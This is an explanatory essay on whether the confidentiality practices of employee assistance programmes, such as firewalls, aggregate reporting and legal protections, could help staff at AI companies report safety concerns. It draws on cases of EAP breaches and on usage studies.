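# Confidential employee assistance programmes and safety reporting at AI companies: would the same separation from the employer help staff speak up?

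## What are the two kinds of channel being compared?

An employee assistance programme (EAP) is an employer-funded service that gives staff confidential short-term counselling and referrals. A reporting channel is any route an organisation sets up for staff to report misconduct or safety concerns, such as a hotline, a web form or a named officer. Companies that build advanced AI, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run reporting channels through which staff can warn that a model is dangerous or that the company has broken its own safety rules. In both cases, an employee tells something awkward to a stranger whom the employer pays, directly or indirectly, and has to trust that the wrong person won't find out. EAPs have decades of practice at keeping what staff say from the employer, so they are a natural place to look for ideas about getting AI staff to speak up, although the two services have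 very different purposes.

### What an EAP does

The *Work Life FAQ* of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, defines an employee assistance programme (EAP) as a voluntary, work-based programme that offers free and confidential assessments, short-term counselling, referrals and follow-up. It helps employees with personal or work-related problems, such as alcohol misuse, stress, grief, family difficulties and psychological disorders. Many EAPs also help with legal and financial matters, or with finding care for a child or an elderly parent.

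Canadian employers usually contract with an outside vendor to run their employee assistance programmes, according to Opening Minds' *Employee Assistance Programs and Mental Health*, a guide for employers. Staff can typically call at any hour, and a case usually lasts three to six sessions. Some large organisations employ the counsellors themselves, and others combine the two arrangements. OPM's *Employee Assistance Programs* says that in-house counsellors may understand the agency and its strains better, while staff may trust an outside provider more to be discreet and objective.

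NetCE (2025), a US provider of continuing education, takes psychologists through a typical call. An employee phones to ask for grief counselling. The person who answers takes basic details, screens for dangers such as suicide or violence, and passes the caller to an affiliated counsellor. The counsellor assesses the employee, then either provides a few sessions of support or refers them to longer treatment elsewhere, suggesting at least three providers the counsellor has already vetted. NetCE stresses that this is not therapy. The counsellor need not make a diagnosis, and asks about attendance, the last performance review and relations with the supervisor, because the programme exists to improve work. In practice, the distinction from therapy has become less clear. White and Sharar (2003), in *The Evolution of Employee Assistance*, describe programmes of six or eight visits replacing the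 older routine of assessment, referral and follow-up, with counsellors working much as private therapists do.

The EAP also works for management. In another of NetCE's examples, a manager calls the same service about a struggling employee, and the service coaches the manager on how to document the problem and steer the employee towards counselling. Because an EAP deals with both employees and managers, it needs a firewall, meaning the contracts, rules and technical barriers that stop information held by a support or reporting service from reaching the employer. The employer normally gets an aggregate report, which summarises how many people used the service and for what kinds of problem, without names.

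### From alcohol programmes to outside vendors

The earliest programmes did not have that separation. EAPA's *History of EAPs*, from the British association of EAP professionals, traces the first forerunners to 1917, but the direct ancestors are the alcohol programmes that American companies began in the 1940s. Many of these grew out of informal help from employees who had got sober through Alcoholics Anonymous to colleagues who were still drinking.

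Walsh (1982), in *Employee Assistance Programs*, describes how supervisors referred problem drinkers through a method that practitioners called "constructive confrontation". A supervisor showed the drinker evidence of bad work, and the company then offered a choice between treatment and dismissal. The method relied entirely on the threat to the person's job. Employers knew who needed help because they had picked the person out. Walsh nonetheless lists total confidentiality among the standard components of a programme. This protected the details of the case, and administrators said they needed the employee's permission to tell a supervisor anything beyond the fact that he or she was cooperating.

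Walsh, using federal figures, reports four to six early programmes in the first half of the 1940s, 500 in 1973 and 4,400 by 1979–80. The counts in between are shaky, since Walsh gives 50 programmes in 1950 while White and Sharar give about 50 in 1959. Much of the growth followed a 1970 law that created a national institute on alcoholism. The institute paid for two consultants in every state to promote workplace programmes, and it pressed companies to look for anything that damaged an employee's work, not just drinking. As the scope widened, more people came forward without a push from a supervisor, though supervisors never stopped pushing some employees to seek help.

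Companies meanwhile moved the work from their own medical and personnel departments to outside vendors, which White and Sharar say removed the counsellor from the work site entirely. By the early 2000s, employee assistance programmes covered more than 65 million Americans. White and Sharar criticise the result, arguing that the programme's real client had become the company rather than the employee. If they are right, a counsellor who works off site is not necessarily independent of the company that pays, and the same doubt applies to any outside firm that an AI developer hires to take reports.

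### How occupational health differs

An occupational health service also puts a health professional between staff and employer, but the employer expects some information back. The International Labour Organisation's *Occupational Health Services Convention* (1985), a treaty, defines these services as essentially preventive and makes them responsible for advising both the employer and the workers. It also requires their staff to have full professional independence from both.

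In Britain, the employer asks for an occupational health assessment. The worker may refuse, and the adviser must get the worker's permission before sharing the result, according to *Occupational health assessments* by Acas, the public body that advises on workplace relations. The employer uses the result to decide on lighter duties, a different chair, a phased return or more time off. The Faculty of Occupational Medicine, the British professional body for doctors in the field, tells its members that they may give employers advice on a person's fitness for work, but no diagnosis or clinical detail unless the employee has consented and the employer has a genuine need to know.

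Occupational health gives the employer a conclusion about an employee without the reasons for it, while an EAP is meant to withhold everything about the individual. The same company may sell both services, so an employee could understandably confuse them. Health Assured, a British EAP provider, also takes occupational health referrals from managers, and it tells staff that these end in a written report to the employer.

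### Safety concerns at an AI developer

Reporting channels at AI companies take the usual complaints about fraud or harassment, but also concerns about the technology itself, which staff can raise even if nobody has broken a law. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's products, models or services could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Its examples include gaps in testing or launch procedures, weak protection against known misuse, a new risk from a new capability, and failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's safety framework, the term for a developer's published rules for testing and limiting dangerous models.

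Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 2026, illustrates the kinds of commitments a company could breach. It describes capability thresholds and the protections the company plans for each. One threshold is reached when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The company also undertakes to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and to submit some of those reports to outside reviewers.

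Some concerns under such a framework are easy to check. For example, the records should show whether a team ran a required test before release. It is harder to settle whether a model has become dangerous, because competent colleagues can look at the same results and disagree. Anthropic's framework leans towards this harder kind of question. For future models, it has dropped fixed lists of controls and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. An employee who thinks the argument is weak has a real concern, even though no rule has been broken. OpenAI similarly calls resolving such concerns "a high context endeavor" and recommends ordinary discussion with colleagues first.

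Only people with authority over the model can order a new test, add a safeguard or hold back a release. At Anthropic, one of them is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant training and deployment decisions and receives reports that the company has broken its framework. The board gets a quarterly update on those reports. At OpenAI, the compliance team reviews a concern with subject experts and may pass it to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. The people responsible can change quickly. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and handed its duties to other groups.

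A case manager sits between the employee and these decision makers, and is the first to open a report and decide where it goes. An EAP counsellor can often do the whole job with only the caller's account, but a case manager usually has to take the substance of the report to somebody else.

### Confidential, anonymous and privileged

People use "confidential" loosely, but the differences between confidentiality, anonymity and privilege matter a lot to someone deciding whether to call. In a confidential conversation, the listener knows who is speaking and promises not to pass on the name, while in an anonymous one the listener does not know who is speaking. When a conversation is legally privileged, a court normally cannot force the people involved to disclose what they said to each other.

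EAPs rely mainly on confidentiality. The counsellor generally knows the caller's name but has a duty to keep it from the employer. Confidentiality is much less reassuring when the employer receives the report, because a company can keep its promise while several of its staff learn who complained. OpenAI, for example, undertakes to share names on a "strict need-to-know basis", so some staff will still learn them. This is presumably why AI developers also offer anonymity. People who receive an anonymous report cannot leak the reporter's name, though they can still guess it. Anthropic accepts both anonymous and identified reports of noncompliance. In April 2024, OpenAI opened the Integrity Line, a hotline for anonymous reports, where its compliance team can exchange messages with a reporter without knowing their name.

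Privilege covers fewer conversations than people tend to assume. It usually protects what clients tell their own lawyers, and some legal systems extend it to certain conversations with therapists. In American law, when an employee talks to the company's lawyer about company business, the privilege generally belongs to the company, which can waive it and disclose what the employee said. Where no privilege applies, a court order overrides a promise of confidentiality, and Opening Minds lists court orders among the exceptions to confidentiality in Canadian EAPs.

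### What a firewall can hide

Four kinds of information are at stake, and any of these protections may hide some of them but leave others exposed.

| What the firewall may hide | In a counselling service | In a reporting channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who made contact | The caller's name | The reporter's name |
| That anyone made contact at all | Whether an employee ever called | Whether a report exists |
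| What the person said | The problem and the advice | The facts behind the concern |
| Technical traces | Phone records, log-ins, network addresses | Network addresses, device logs, hidden data in attached files |

A channel can hide a person's name or the fact that they made contact. When a supervisor sends an employee to a programme, the supervisor already knows the name, so what remains to protect is whether the employee went. Walsh found a few company medical departments that protected this. They told the supervisor only that the employee was cooperating with the department's recommendations, a statement that could have meant almost anything. When counsellors worked on company premises, colleagues could see who walked in. With an unsigned safety report, by contrast, the company knows that somebody has made contact but not who.

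Technical traces can undo the other protections even if everyone keeps their promises. A report sent from an office laptop may be traceable to the office through its network address, and the employer's own logs may show which laptop opened the reporting page. OpenAI states that it cannot access the data that would identify an anonymous user of its hotline. That assurance covers the hotline's data, so an employee using a work computer might still be identified through records of the computer's activity.

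Suppose an engineer at an AI developer discovers that her team released a model without a test that the safety framework requires, and she begins to lose sleep over it. If she calls the EAP and it works as intended, she sleeps better, perhaps thinks through her options, and the company never learns that she called. But the model is still in use and nobody has run the test. An EAP can do its job without the employer learning anything about the caller, but a safety channel fails, however well it guards her name, unless what she reported reaches someone with the power to act on it. The question is whether an AI developer could pass on the content of a report while keeping everything else as confidential as an EAP does, and whether more of its staff would then report what they know.

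## How does an assistance programme keep an employee's use hidden from the employer?

An assistance programme keeps an employee's use hidden mainly by leaving names out of everything that goes to the employer. The engineer losing sleep over a missing safety test would have to take this on trust, because she would never see most of the steps. The Washington State EAP, which serves the US state's public employees, publishes its instructions to counsellors, which show how a call like hers would be handled from start to finish.

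### From first contact to invoice

The caller first fills in an online form with her personal details and signs Washington State EAP's *Client Statement of Understanding* (2025). The statement requires the programme to get her written consent before sharing information about her care, with some listed exceptions. Programme staff read the form, carry out a short assessment and choose a counsellor. Staff now know her name and her reason for calling, but the employer has received nothing.

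Under Washington State EAP's *Contracted EAP Provider Guidelines* (2025), the programme offers a case to a counsellor in an email that gives a case number but no identifying details. The counsellor logs in to the programme's case management system to find out who the client is, then contacts the client directly. Counsellors write a summary note in the same system after each session and file closing details within ten days of the last one. They may not keep a client's name or date of birth on their own computers or phones, and they must use the case number when they email the programme's office. By the time the case closes, the programme has a record of the problem, the sessions and the advice, but the employer does not.

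Counsellors may not contact the employer unless the programme authorises it. If the engineer wanted her counsellor to speak to her manager, she would have to go through the programme's office. Washington State EAP also tells counsellors not to advocate for either side, not to comment on legal action against the employer, and to help people use the organisation's internal systems. A counsellor who followed these instructions would probably refer the engineer to her company's own reporting channel and do nothing more.

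Payment could easily reveal to an employer who has used the programme, since an ordinary medical bill names the patient. Washington's programme pays its outside counsellors $100 per clinical hour, normally up to $300 a case, once they have filed the closing record. The counsellor's claim for payment has to identify the case, but it goes to the programme and not to the agency where the client works.

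An outside vendor can charge the employer without counting cases. Lee County's *Employee Assistance Program Services Agreement*, a contract between a Florida county and the insurer Aetna for 2024 to 2026, sets the main price at $2.60 per employee per month. The county sends Aetna its current headcount and pays the same however many employees call. At that rate, an employer with 1,000 staff would pay $2,600 a month, and its accounts department would have no reason to ask who had used the service. A few extras are charged per case, such as $750 for managing a substance-abuse case under federal transport rules. In those cases the employer is already dealing with the specialist, so it learns little from the invoice.

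The same contract lets the county audit Aetna's processes only once a year, without access to information that identifies anyone. Aetna may remove the names from its records and use the records for statistics or product development. Under a standard clause, the agreement has no intended third-party beneficiaries. An employee whose name leaked would therefore struggle to sue under the contract, because Aetna made its contractual promise to the county.

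### What the aggregate report can give away

The employer wants to know whether anyone uses the programme it pays for. *Employee Assistance Program Confidentiality*, from the US provider Canopy, describes aggregate reports that give the number of users each month, including dependants, and the hours used. Lee County can get quarterly reports, but they become annual if use stays below 1% for two reporting periods in a row.

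Leaving out names is not enough to hide an employee's use when the group is small. In a team of 30 where each person has a 5% chance of using the programme in a given year, an average of 1.5 people will use it. If they decide independently, the chance that exactly one or two do so is about 60%. A report for that team might show "one case, alcohol". The manager, who knows all 30 people, may remember that one of them asked for several Thursday afternoons off, and can then make a good guess at who it was.

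With a minimum group size, the provider prevents this by not reporting on the team separately. If the minimum were 300 staff, for example, the provider would merge the team into a department of that size. At the same rate of use, the report would show around 15 cases, and the manager could not tell whether any of them came from the team.

The provider also has to make sure that nobody can work out a small group's figures by subtraction. If one report gives 15 cases for the whole department and another gives 14 for the 270 people outside the team, anyone can work out that the team had one. The minimum has to apply to the group left over as well as to the groups in the reports.

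Some providers base the reporting minimum on the number of cases instead of the number of staff. Reading's *EAP Reporting* describes the thresholds at Unmind, a workplace mental health company. A basic breakdown requires at least six cases. More detailed ones, such as the problems people brought, require 30 cases in total and six in each named category. A team of 30 with 5% annual use would reach six cases in about one year in 300, so it would almost never get its own breakdown under such a rule. Unmind also cannot filter the report by department, because it cannot match EAP case records to its users' accounts. This protects employees better than a promise not to look, because Unmind could not produce a departmental figure even if a manager asked for one.

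Unmind shows employers the total number of active cases, however low, and counts a case as active from its opening until the latest recorded session. In a very small company, the employer could therefore see that a single case opened in January and ran until March. A programme can decline a request that risks identifying employees. In one of NetCE's teaching examples, a company committee asks its EAP to track employees' problems by department. The EAP realises that several departments have only a few people, and helps the committee find another way to spot management trouble.

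### In-house and outside programmes

When the employer runs the programme itself, the records may be kept very close to the people who make decisions about staff. OPM's *Employee Counseling Services Program Records* describes the agency's files on its own employees. The files are kept in the human resources office, whose director is responsible for them, and staff retrieve them by name. They can include a diagnosis and notes of what the employee told the counsellor. The agency protects the files by keeping them in locked cabinets, limiting access to employees directly involved in its alcohol and drug abuse prevention work, and shredding or burning them, normally three to five years after the last contact. It may also disclose records to the Justice Department to defend a claim based on an employee's mental or physical condition, so the opposing lawyers could read the counselling notes of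 an employee who brings such a claim.

Washington's programme belongs to the state but is in a separate department, so most of the employees it serves have their records kept outside their own agency. The University of Arkansas System's assistance programmes keep their own notes, which do not enter the personnel file or any other university record.

To see a file held by an outside vendor, a manager would have to persuade another company to break its contract and probably the law, whereas in an in-house programme the manager might only have to pressure a colleague. Keeping the files outside the employer seems to me the vendor's main advantage, but the vendor still depends on the employer for money. Lee County, for example, can leave its contract at the end of any contract year with 31 days' notice, so its vendor has a reason to keep the county happy.

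Counsellors can work on or off site whether the employer or an outside vendor employs them. NetCE points out that a school system may employ its own counsellors but put them in a building elsewhere, while a factory may have an outside vendor's counsellor on site several days a week. It also matters that the programme looks separate from the employer. In another NetCE example, an EAP manager at a benefits fair declines to wear the human resources department's T-shirt.

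### Which rules bind the employer?

Most of the rules bind whoever holds the record, and fewer stop an employer from trying to get it. Washington State has both kinds. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 41.04.730* (1990) requires strict confidence in the programme for state employees. *RCW 49.44.220* (2022) makes it unlawful for an employer to obtain identifiable information about an employee's participation in an assistance programme, with some exceptions. It took effect on 9 June 2022, according to the law firm Miller Nash. Both statutes also forbid employers to consider participation, or a refusal to participate, in decisions about job security, promotion or discipline.

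| Rule | Does it bind the provider? | Does it bind the employer? |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Yes, if the programme provides counselling | Not directly |
| 42 CFR Part 2, US rules on substance-use records | Yes, if the programme falls under the rules | Mainly where it runs such a programme or receives its records |
| Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) | Not its main target | Yes, with 15 or more employees |
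| US licensing duties | Yes, through the individual counsellor | No |
| RCW 41.04.730 | Yes, the state's own programme | Yes, in decisions about state employees |
| RCW 49.44.220 | Yes, a duty of confidentiality | Yes, including a ban on obtaining the information |
| UK and EU data protection law | Yes | Yes |
| UK and EU professional codes | Yes, through the individual counsellor | No |

HIPAA treats an EAP that provides counselling as a health plan. According to Thomson Reuters' *Can Our Company Require a Third-Party EAP Vendor to Provide Us With Reports*, the programme cannot even tell an employer that a worker attended drug counselling unless the worker has signed an authorisation or an exception applies. HHS, the federal health department, says in its guidance on wellness programmes that HIPAA protects information held by a health plan the employer sponsors but does not directly apply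 to the employer. This gap matters because, according to Thomson Reuters, an employer may require employees to sign an authorisation to keep their jobs, though not to get treatment.

The rules in 42 CFR Part 2 protect the identity, diagnosis and treatment of patients in substance-use programmes that a federal agency runs, regulates or assists. OPM's *Employee Assistance Program (EAP)* tells federal staff that the rules carry penalties for releasing this information without authorisation. The rules would matter a great deal to an employee with a drinking problem, but probably not to an engineer who calls about insomnia.

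The ADA limits what the employer can ask and disclose. The EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, says in its *Questions and Answers* that an employer can generally ask about a current employee's health only if the question relates to the job and the business needs the answer. The employer normally needs objective evidence that a medical condition will stop the person doing the job or make them dangerous. It must keep anything it learns about a medical condition confidential and out of the personnel file, and the EEOC applies this even to information the employee volunteers. These rules protect medical information, so they would do little to keep a call about a mortgage private.

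A US state can also revoke a counsellor's licence for breaching confidentiality, a penalty the employer doesn't face.

In the UK and the EU, data protection law binds both the programme's provider and the employer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU, health information is a special category of data that nobody may handle without a specific legal ground. An employer that obtained a list of callers would need its own ground for keeping it. Consent is also harder to rely on than in the US, because it must be freely given, and European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Professional codes add a duty of confidentiality that applies only to the counsellor. In Britain anyone may use the title of counsellor, so the code of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy binds only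 its members. Germany makes it a crime for doctors and psychologists to reveal a client's secrets.

### When a supervisor sends the employee

Formal referrals by a supervisor are a deliberate exception to this confidentiality. In Washington's programme, the supervisor or human resources department makes a formal referral by phoning the programme before the employee does, because of the employee's poor attendance, performance or conduct. The counsellor then has to tell the programme whether the employee kept the appointment, and the programme tells the employer. If a manager only suggests calling, the programme treats the referral as informal and is not told about it.

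The employee commonly signs a release before the programme tells the supervisor anything, and how much the supervisor learns depends on its wording. The University of Missouri System's *If I talk to an Employee Assistance Program (EAP) counselor, is it confidential?* describes a release that lets the supervisor confirm only that the employee made an appointment and whether they attended. The University of Arkansas System also confirms how long the appointment lasted. Washington's 1990 statute itself lets management learn four things after a referral for poor performance: whether the employee made an appointment, when they arrived and left, whether they agreed to follow the counsellor's advice, and whether they have further appointments. The third goes beyond attendance because it shows the employer how the employee responded to the counselling.

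Federal Occupational Health, which provides employee assistance programmes to US government agencies, gives confirmation of attendance to the employee, who decides whether to show it to a supervisor. The employer can still get evidence of attendance, but the programme never has to contact the employer about a particular person.

An employee may have good reasons to sign a release. OPM gives the example of someone facing discipline who wants to show their supervisor that they are dealing with the problem, in which case the supervisor may hold off. But an employee who signs under threat of dismissal has little choice. In one NetCE example, a police officer who has drawn three complaints from the public avoids discipline by agreeing to attend counselling. Washington's state programme does not allow mandatory referrals. Its 2022 statute nevertheless lets employers learn about attendance that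 they made a condition of continued employment, which is in tension with the ban on considering participation in decisions about job security.

Opening Minds notes that Canadian employers may also record a formal referral in the personnel file, even though the counselling remains confidential.

Outside supervisor referrals, Washington State EAP's *Confidentiality Notice (HIPAA Notice)* limits a signed release of information to 90 days and lets the client withdraw it in writing.

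### When the programme may break confidence

Programmes list much the same exceptions to confidentiality. The University of Missouri System lists a threat of harm to the client or others, abuse or neglect of a child or vulnerable adult, and a court order or subpoena (a legal demand for evidence). The Government of Manitoba's *Employee and Family Assistance Program* gives its staff in Canada a nearly identical list, but its abuse exception mentions only children. OPM adds that programme staff must inform the police when a client commits or threatens a crime that would harm someone else or cause substantial property damage.

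These exceptions mostly send information to someone other than the employer. If there is an imminent danger, the Washington State EAP may warn a potential victim, call the police, seek a hospital bed or contact the client's emergency contact. It reports suspected abuse to the authorities responsible for protecting the victim.

Legal disputes are riskier for the employee, because the employer may be the opponent. Canopy warns clients that signing a workers' compensation claim, which seeks payment for an injury or illness caused by work, gives blanket permission to release their health records. It promises to contact them before releasing anything. If the engineer later claimed that the company had made her ill, the company might be able to see the counselling notes she had tried to keep from it.

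EAPs at US nuclear power plants must tell the employer about some employees who pose a safety risk. Federal rules reproduced by FindLaw in January 2025 require plants to offer an EAP as part of a scheme that checks whether staff are fit for duty. A plant cannot require routine reports of who came forward voluntarily or what help they sought. But if EAP staff determine that a person poses, or has posed, an immediate hazard to themselves or others, they must tell the scheme's managers, even without a written waiver. This includes an employee who has been impaired by drugs or alcohol at work and has a continuing disorder that makes a repeat likely. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of information* (2014) then lets the plant share personal information without consent among staff who need it to judge fitness, audit the scheme or carry out some human resources work.

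The nuclear rule covers hazards that arise from the employee's own condition or conduct. It does not require a counsellor to pass on an employee's worry that the plant itself is unsafe, and an AI engineer's worry about a model would fit the usual exceptions no better. Washington's 2022 statute is looser, because its ban does not cover disclosures made to reduce a perceived threat to the public. That might allow a counsellor to warn the company about a dangerous model, if no other duty of confidence prevented it. But the statute does not require this, and few counsellors could judge whether the engineer was right.

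## Does the separation hold, and do employees trust it?

In July 2024, the BBC accused Health Assured, one of Britain's largest EAP providers, of letting client companies listen to confidential helpline calls. Keeping names out of reports and invoices does little to protect callers' confidentiality if client companies can listen to the calls.

### What happened at Health Assured

The BBC's *File on 4* alleged that clients listened to calls without the callers' knowledge or permission (Browne, 2024, *Health Assured denies report it breached confidentiality of callers*). Counsellors who had worked at Health Assured told the BBC that the practice was "highly inappropriate", and lawyers said it risked breaching privacy and data protection laws. The programme also raised concerns about recruitment days at which candidates for counselling jobs could listen to live calls, and about the company sending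 calls to other departments of its parent, Peninsula Group, at busy times.

Health Assured's chief executive, Bertrand Stern-Gillet, called the claims "categorically untrue" and complained that the BBC had given the company no evidence to investigate. He said a call could have reached other Peninsula staff only if someone had dialled the wrong number. He confirmed that job candidates had listened in, but said they were qualified counsellors under confidentiality agreements who observed briefly and had no information that would identify the caller. That defence is fairly convincing for a candidate who has never met the caller, but it would be weak for a visiting client, who might recognise a colleague's voice. The statements Browne quotes contain only a general denial of the allegation about clients.

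The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) was already looking into the company. In March 2024, the BBC's *Workplace mental health service firm faces investigation* had reported claims by current and former staff that they had targets for keeping calls short and limiting referrals to therapy. Health Assured denied targeting counsellors on limiting referrals. *EAPA publishes results of Health Assured investigation* (Roberts, 2026) recounts that the BACP temporarily suspended its accreditation of the counselling service after the July report. Health Assured now describes itself as the only British EAP provider with BACP accreditation.

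The trade body took much longer. After reports of the suspension, EAPA UK said in its *Updated statement from UK EAPA concerning the BBC File on 4 allegations* that it hoped to give an outcome within days, but it did not give one until March 2026. In *BBC File on 4 Allegations*, its board concluded that "a few aspects of the actions described" fell short of its code of ethics, particularly on confidentiality and informed consent. The board did not specify which aspects, so the finding leaves open whether client companies heard any calls. It asked for a further independent audit and expected to take no other action. According to Simons (2026), in *EAPA finds Health Assured did not meet expected ethical standards*, Health Assured did not dispute the conclusions and said it had updated its procedures, but did not explain what it had changed. An employee reading these accounts could not tell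 what had gone wrong or whether the company had fixed it.

The story also affected services that had nothing to do with the allegations. The West Yorkshire Staff Mental Health and Wellbeing Hub, which offers therapy to health and care workers, told those workers that it was not an EAP and would never bring anyone else into a conversation without the client's knowledge and consent.

### Other leaks

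Canadian regulators have described smaller failures in more detail. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Employee Assistance Provider Investigated under Personal Information Protection Act* (2007) concerns a worker who failed a drug and alcohol test, after which his employer's EAP provider assessed whether he could return to work. He signed a form releasing "assessment / treatment summaries" to the employer, but expected the employer to receive only the recommendations. The provider's psychologist sent the employer and the worker's union a three-page report that summarised the clinical interview, included personal information about the worker's wife, and described an earlier visit he had made on his own initiative.

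The disclosure of the earlier visit is the most worrying part, because the separation exists mainly to keep such visits from the employer. The regulator found that the provider had broken Alberta's privacy law, even though it had thorough policies and explained them clearly to staff. The provider agreed to make the form more precise and to remind staff to disclose as little as possible.

In another case, a counsellor broke confidence because she thought a client might kill herself. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Counsellor/client miscommunication leads to distressing consequences* describes a phone call in which the counsellor kept asking the client whether she "had a plan". The client thought this meant plans for the evening, said yes, and added that it was none of the counsellor's business. The counselling firm alerted the emergency services, one of which was the client's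 employer, so her supervisor and co-workers found out she was using the EAP. The police decided she was in no danger. When they phoned the counsellor to say so, the counsellor asked for a representative of the employer to join the call. The firm settled the complaint and told its counsellors to give emergency workers only essential information, and to disclose nothing more once the immediate risk had passed.

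Hackers can steal employees' records even when the provider never shares them with the employer. In March 2021, hackers stole data on roughly 4,000 users of Homewood Health, a large Canadian provider, and put it up for auction. According to The Link's *Mental health data of 700 Concordia employees leaked by hackers*, the files listed names, workplaces and addresses beside the services people had sought, including counselling for depression. Homewood said it had no evidence of misuse and considered the risk low.

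The separation between Homewood and employers then made it harder to warn the victims. Thompson (2022), in *Data breach at EFAP provider Homewood Health*, told staff at the University of Waterloo that the university did not know whose data the hackers had taken, because Homewood gave it only anonymous statistics. Employees had to contact Homewood to find out. Concordia University, in Montreal, notified its faculty in February 2022, almost a year after the theft. Some of Concordia's teaching assistants wanted the university to run its own service instead, and one argued that staff had lost their oversight through outsourcing.

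However, in-house services have had failures too. Slaw's *Using Patient Health Information in Human Resources Investigation* reports that Alberta Health Services, a public health authority, used information from an employee's addiction counselling against him in a human resources investigation. His psychiatrist had referred him there as a patient, and the provider happened to be his employer. The counselling was not part of a standard EAP, but any employer that keeps counselling notes could be tempted to use them in the same way.

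The law may also protect files kept by an in-house programme less than employees assume. In Ontario, a city employee complained that a nurse in the city's employee assistance unit had told management about an insurer's email and her conversations with him. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Return to work program not a health information custodian* reports that the programme was not one of the bodies that have most of the duties under the province's health privacy law.

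An employer can also punish an in-house counsellor for taking an employee's side. Business Management Daily's *Don't fire EAP counselor for backing worker* describes a consultant in the EAP of Carilion, an American hospital group, who suggested that an employee alleging harassment might have a legal case. Carilion punished the consultant, and the court said this only added to the company's legal risk.

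One American case is particularly relevant to staff who raise concerns, because the employer allegedly used the EAP against a woman who had complained. The EEOC (2024) alleged that the grocery chain Weis Markets failed to deal with her report of sexual harassment and later made EAP participation a condition of keeping her job. According to the legal complaint, as reported by HR Dive, several co-workers had said they feared she would report them, and she would have had to authorise the release of her counselling records. She refused, and the company fired her. Weis Markets settled for $75,000 before the court made any findings, and agreed not to require EAP participation that involves unlawful medical questions.

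Courts have sometimes kept EAP records confidential. Oksana Oleszko sued the State Compensation Insurance Fund, a Californian workers' compensation insurer, for discrimination and asked for information from its EAP. In 2001, a federal appeals court held that the privilege between psychotherapist and patient protected that information. Confidentiality around counselling can therefore also keep evidence from an employee with a grievance.

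None of these cases shows how often firewalls fail. Employees can complain only about leaks they discover, and a manager who learns something improperly has good reason to keep quiet.

### How many employees use an EAP?

EAP use is usually low, but the figures vary so much that it is hard to say how low. Opening Minds puts annual use of EAP counselling in Canada at 1.2% to 11.3% of those eligible. Among US federal employees, 13% had used an EAP-related service in the previous 12 months, according to OPM's *2017 Federal Work Life Survey*. That survey is old, and it counts the programmes' other services as well as counselling. In the same survey, 55% of employees wanted to use at least one of these services.

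Health Assured's figures for 2023 show how much a provider's usage rate depends on what it counts. The company covered 13 million workers and delivered more than 245,000 counselling sessions, according to the BBC. Stern-Gillet says in Make Difference Media's *Those negative news stories* that it received over 475,000 contacts that year. That is 3.7 contacts, or 1.9 sessions, for every 100 workers. *Mental Health Benefits Employees Actually Use*, from the American provider AllOne Health, gives an average of 3.4 sessions per case for its own clients. If Health Assured's average was the same, it had about 72,000 cases, or 0.6 per 100 workers. A salesperson could therefore report usage for the same year as 3.7% or 0.6%. Contacts also include repeat calls. One suicidal man, who told the BBC that he had to ring three times before Health Assured put him in touch with a local therapist, would have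 counted as three contacts.

Providers also differ in what they count as use. At AllOne Health, 23% of use is for work-life services rather than counselling. Converge International, an Australian provider, counts only employees who book a counselling or coaching session, and complains that some competitors include people who just looked at wellbeing material.

The reported usage rate also depends on the denominator, because many programmes cover relatives. Suppose 60 people use a programme that covers 1,000 employees and 2,000 family members. The rate is 6% if the provider divides by employees and 2% if it divides by everyone eligible.

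Even a carefully counted usage rate is a poor measure of trust. *The impact of COVID-19 on an employee assistance programme*, a study of a multinational insurer, argues that heavy use is a sign of serious problems, because employees tend to call only after something has gone wrong. If 12% of staff call at one company and 4% at another, the first may be a worse place to work rather than one whose staff trust the programme more.

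### Why do people stay away?

The most direct evidence comes from workers who had access to an EAP but had not used one. *Comparing barriers to employee assistance program utilization* (Siddiqui, Mencia Ledo and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews of about an hour each with 15 Canadian and 15 American workers in this position. The researchers sorted 295 quotations from the interviews by theme.

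| Theme of the quotation | Canada (155 quotations) | US (140 quotations) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing about the service | 39 (25%) | 33 (24%) | 72 (24%) |
| Not needing help, or not badly enough | 38 (25%) | 20 (14%) | 58 (20%) |
| Distrust of confidentiality, fear of the employer | 19 (12%) | 16 (11%) | 35 (12%) |
| Stigma and fear of judgement at work | 13 (8%) | 4 (3%) | 17 (6%) |

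Fear that the employer would find out came up about half as often as ignorance of the service, but twice as often as stigma. These comparisons count quotations rather than people, so one talkative interviewee could shift them noticeably. Some interviewees doubted that the service would help, for example because a stranger could not get to know them in such a short time. At least one author is affiliated with TELUS Health, which sells EAPs.

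The themes also overlap. One Canadian was put off seeking help because he thought he would have to go through his supervisor. The researchers treated this as a worry about confidentiality, but it could equally be a misunderstanding of how the service works. An American said she worried about her employer finding out and would prefer a third-party service. Most employers already outsource their EAPs, according to Business Management Daily, so hers may have been run by a third party without her knowing. For these two, a clear explanation of the service might help as much as a stricter separation from the employer.

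Neither would solve the problem of a third interviewee, who could only hint at his difficulties because they involved confidential matters at work. The engineer worried about an untested model would be in the same position if the details were company secrets. Even if she were sure that nobody would pass on her name, she might not know whether she could tell the counsellor what the model does.

Federal employees gave broadly similar reasons. OPM blames low use on stigma, poor awareness and little support from agencies. More employees said they had no need of the programme than cited privacy concerns or a lack of information, according to Federal News Network's *Federal employees who telework are happier and more engaged at work*. But OPM is part of the government, and employees who distrust their employer may feel safer saying they don't need the programme than admitting that distrust in the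 employer's own survey.

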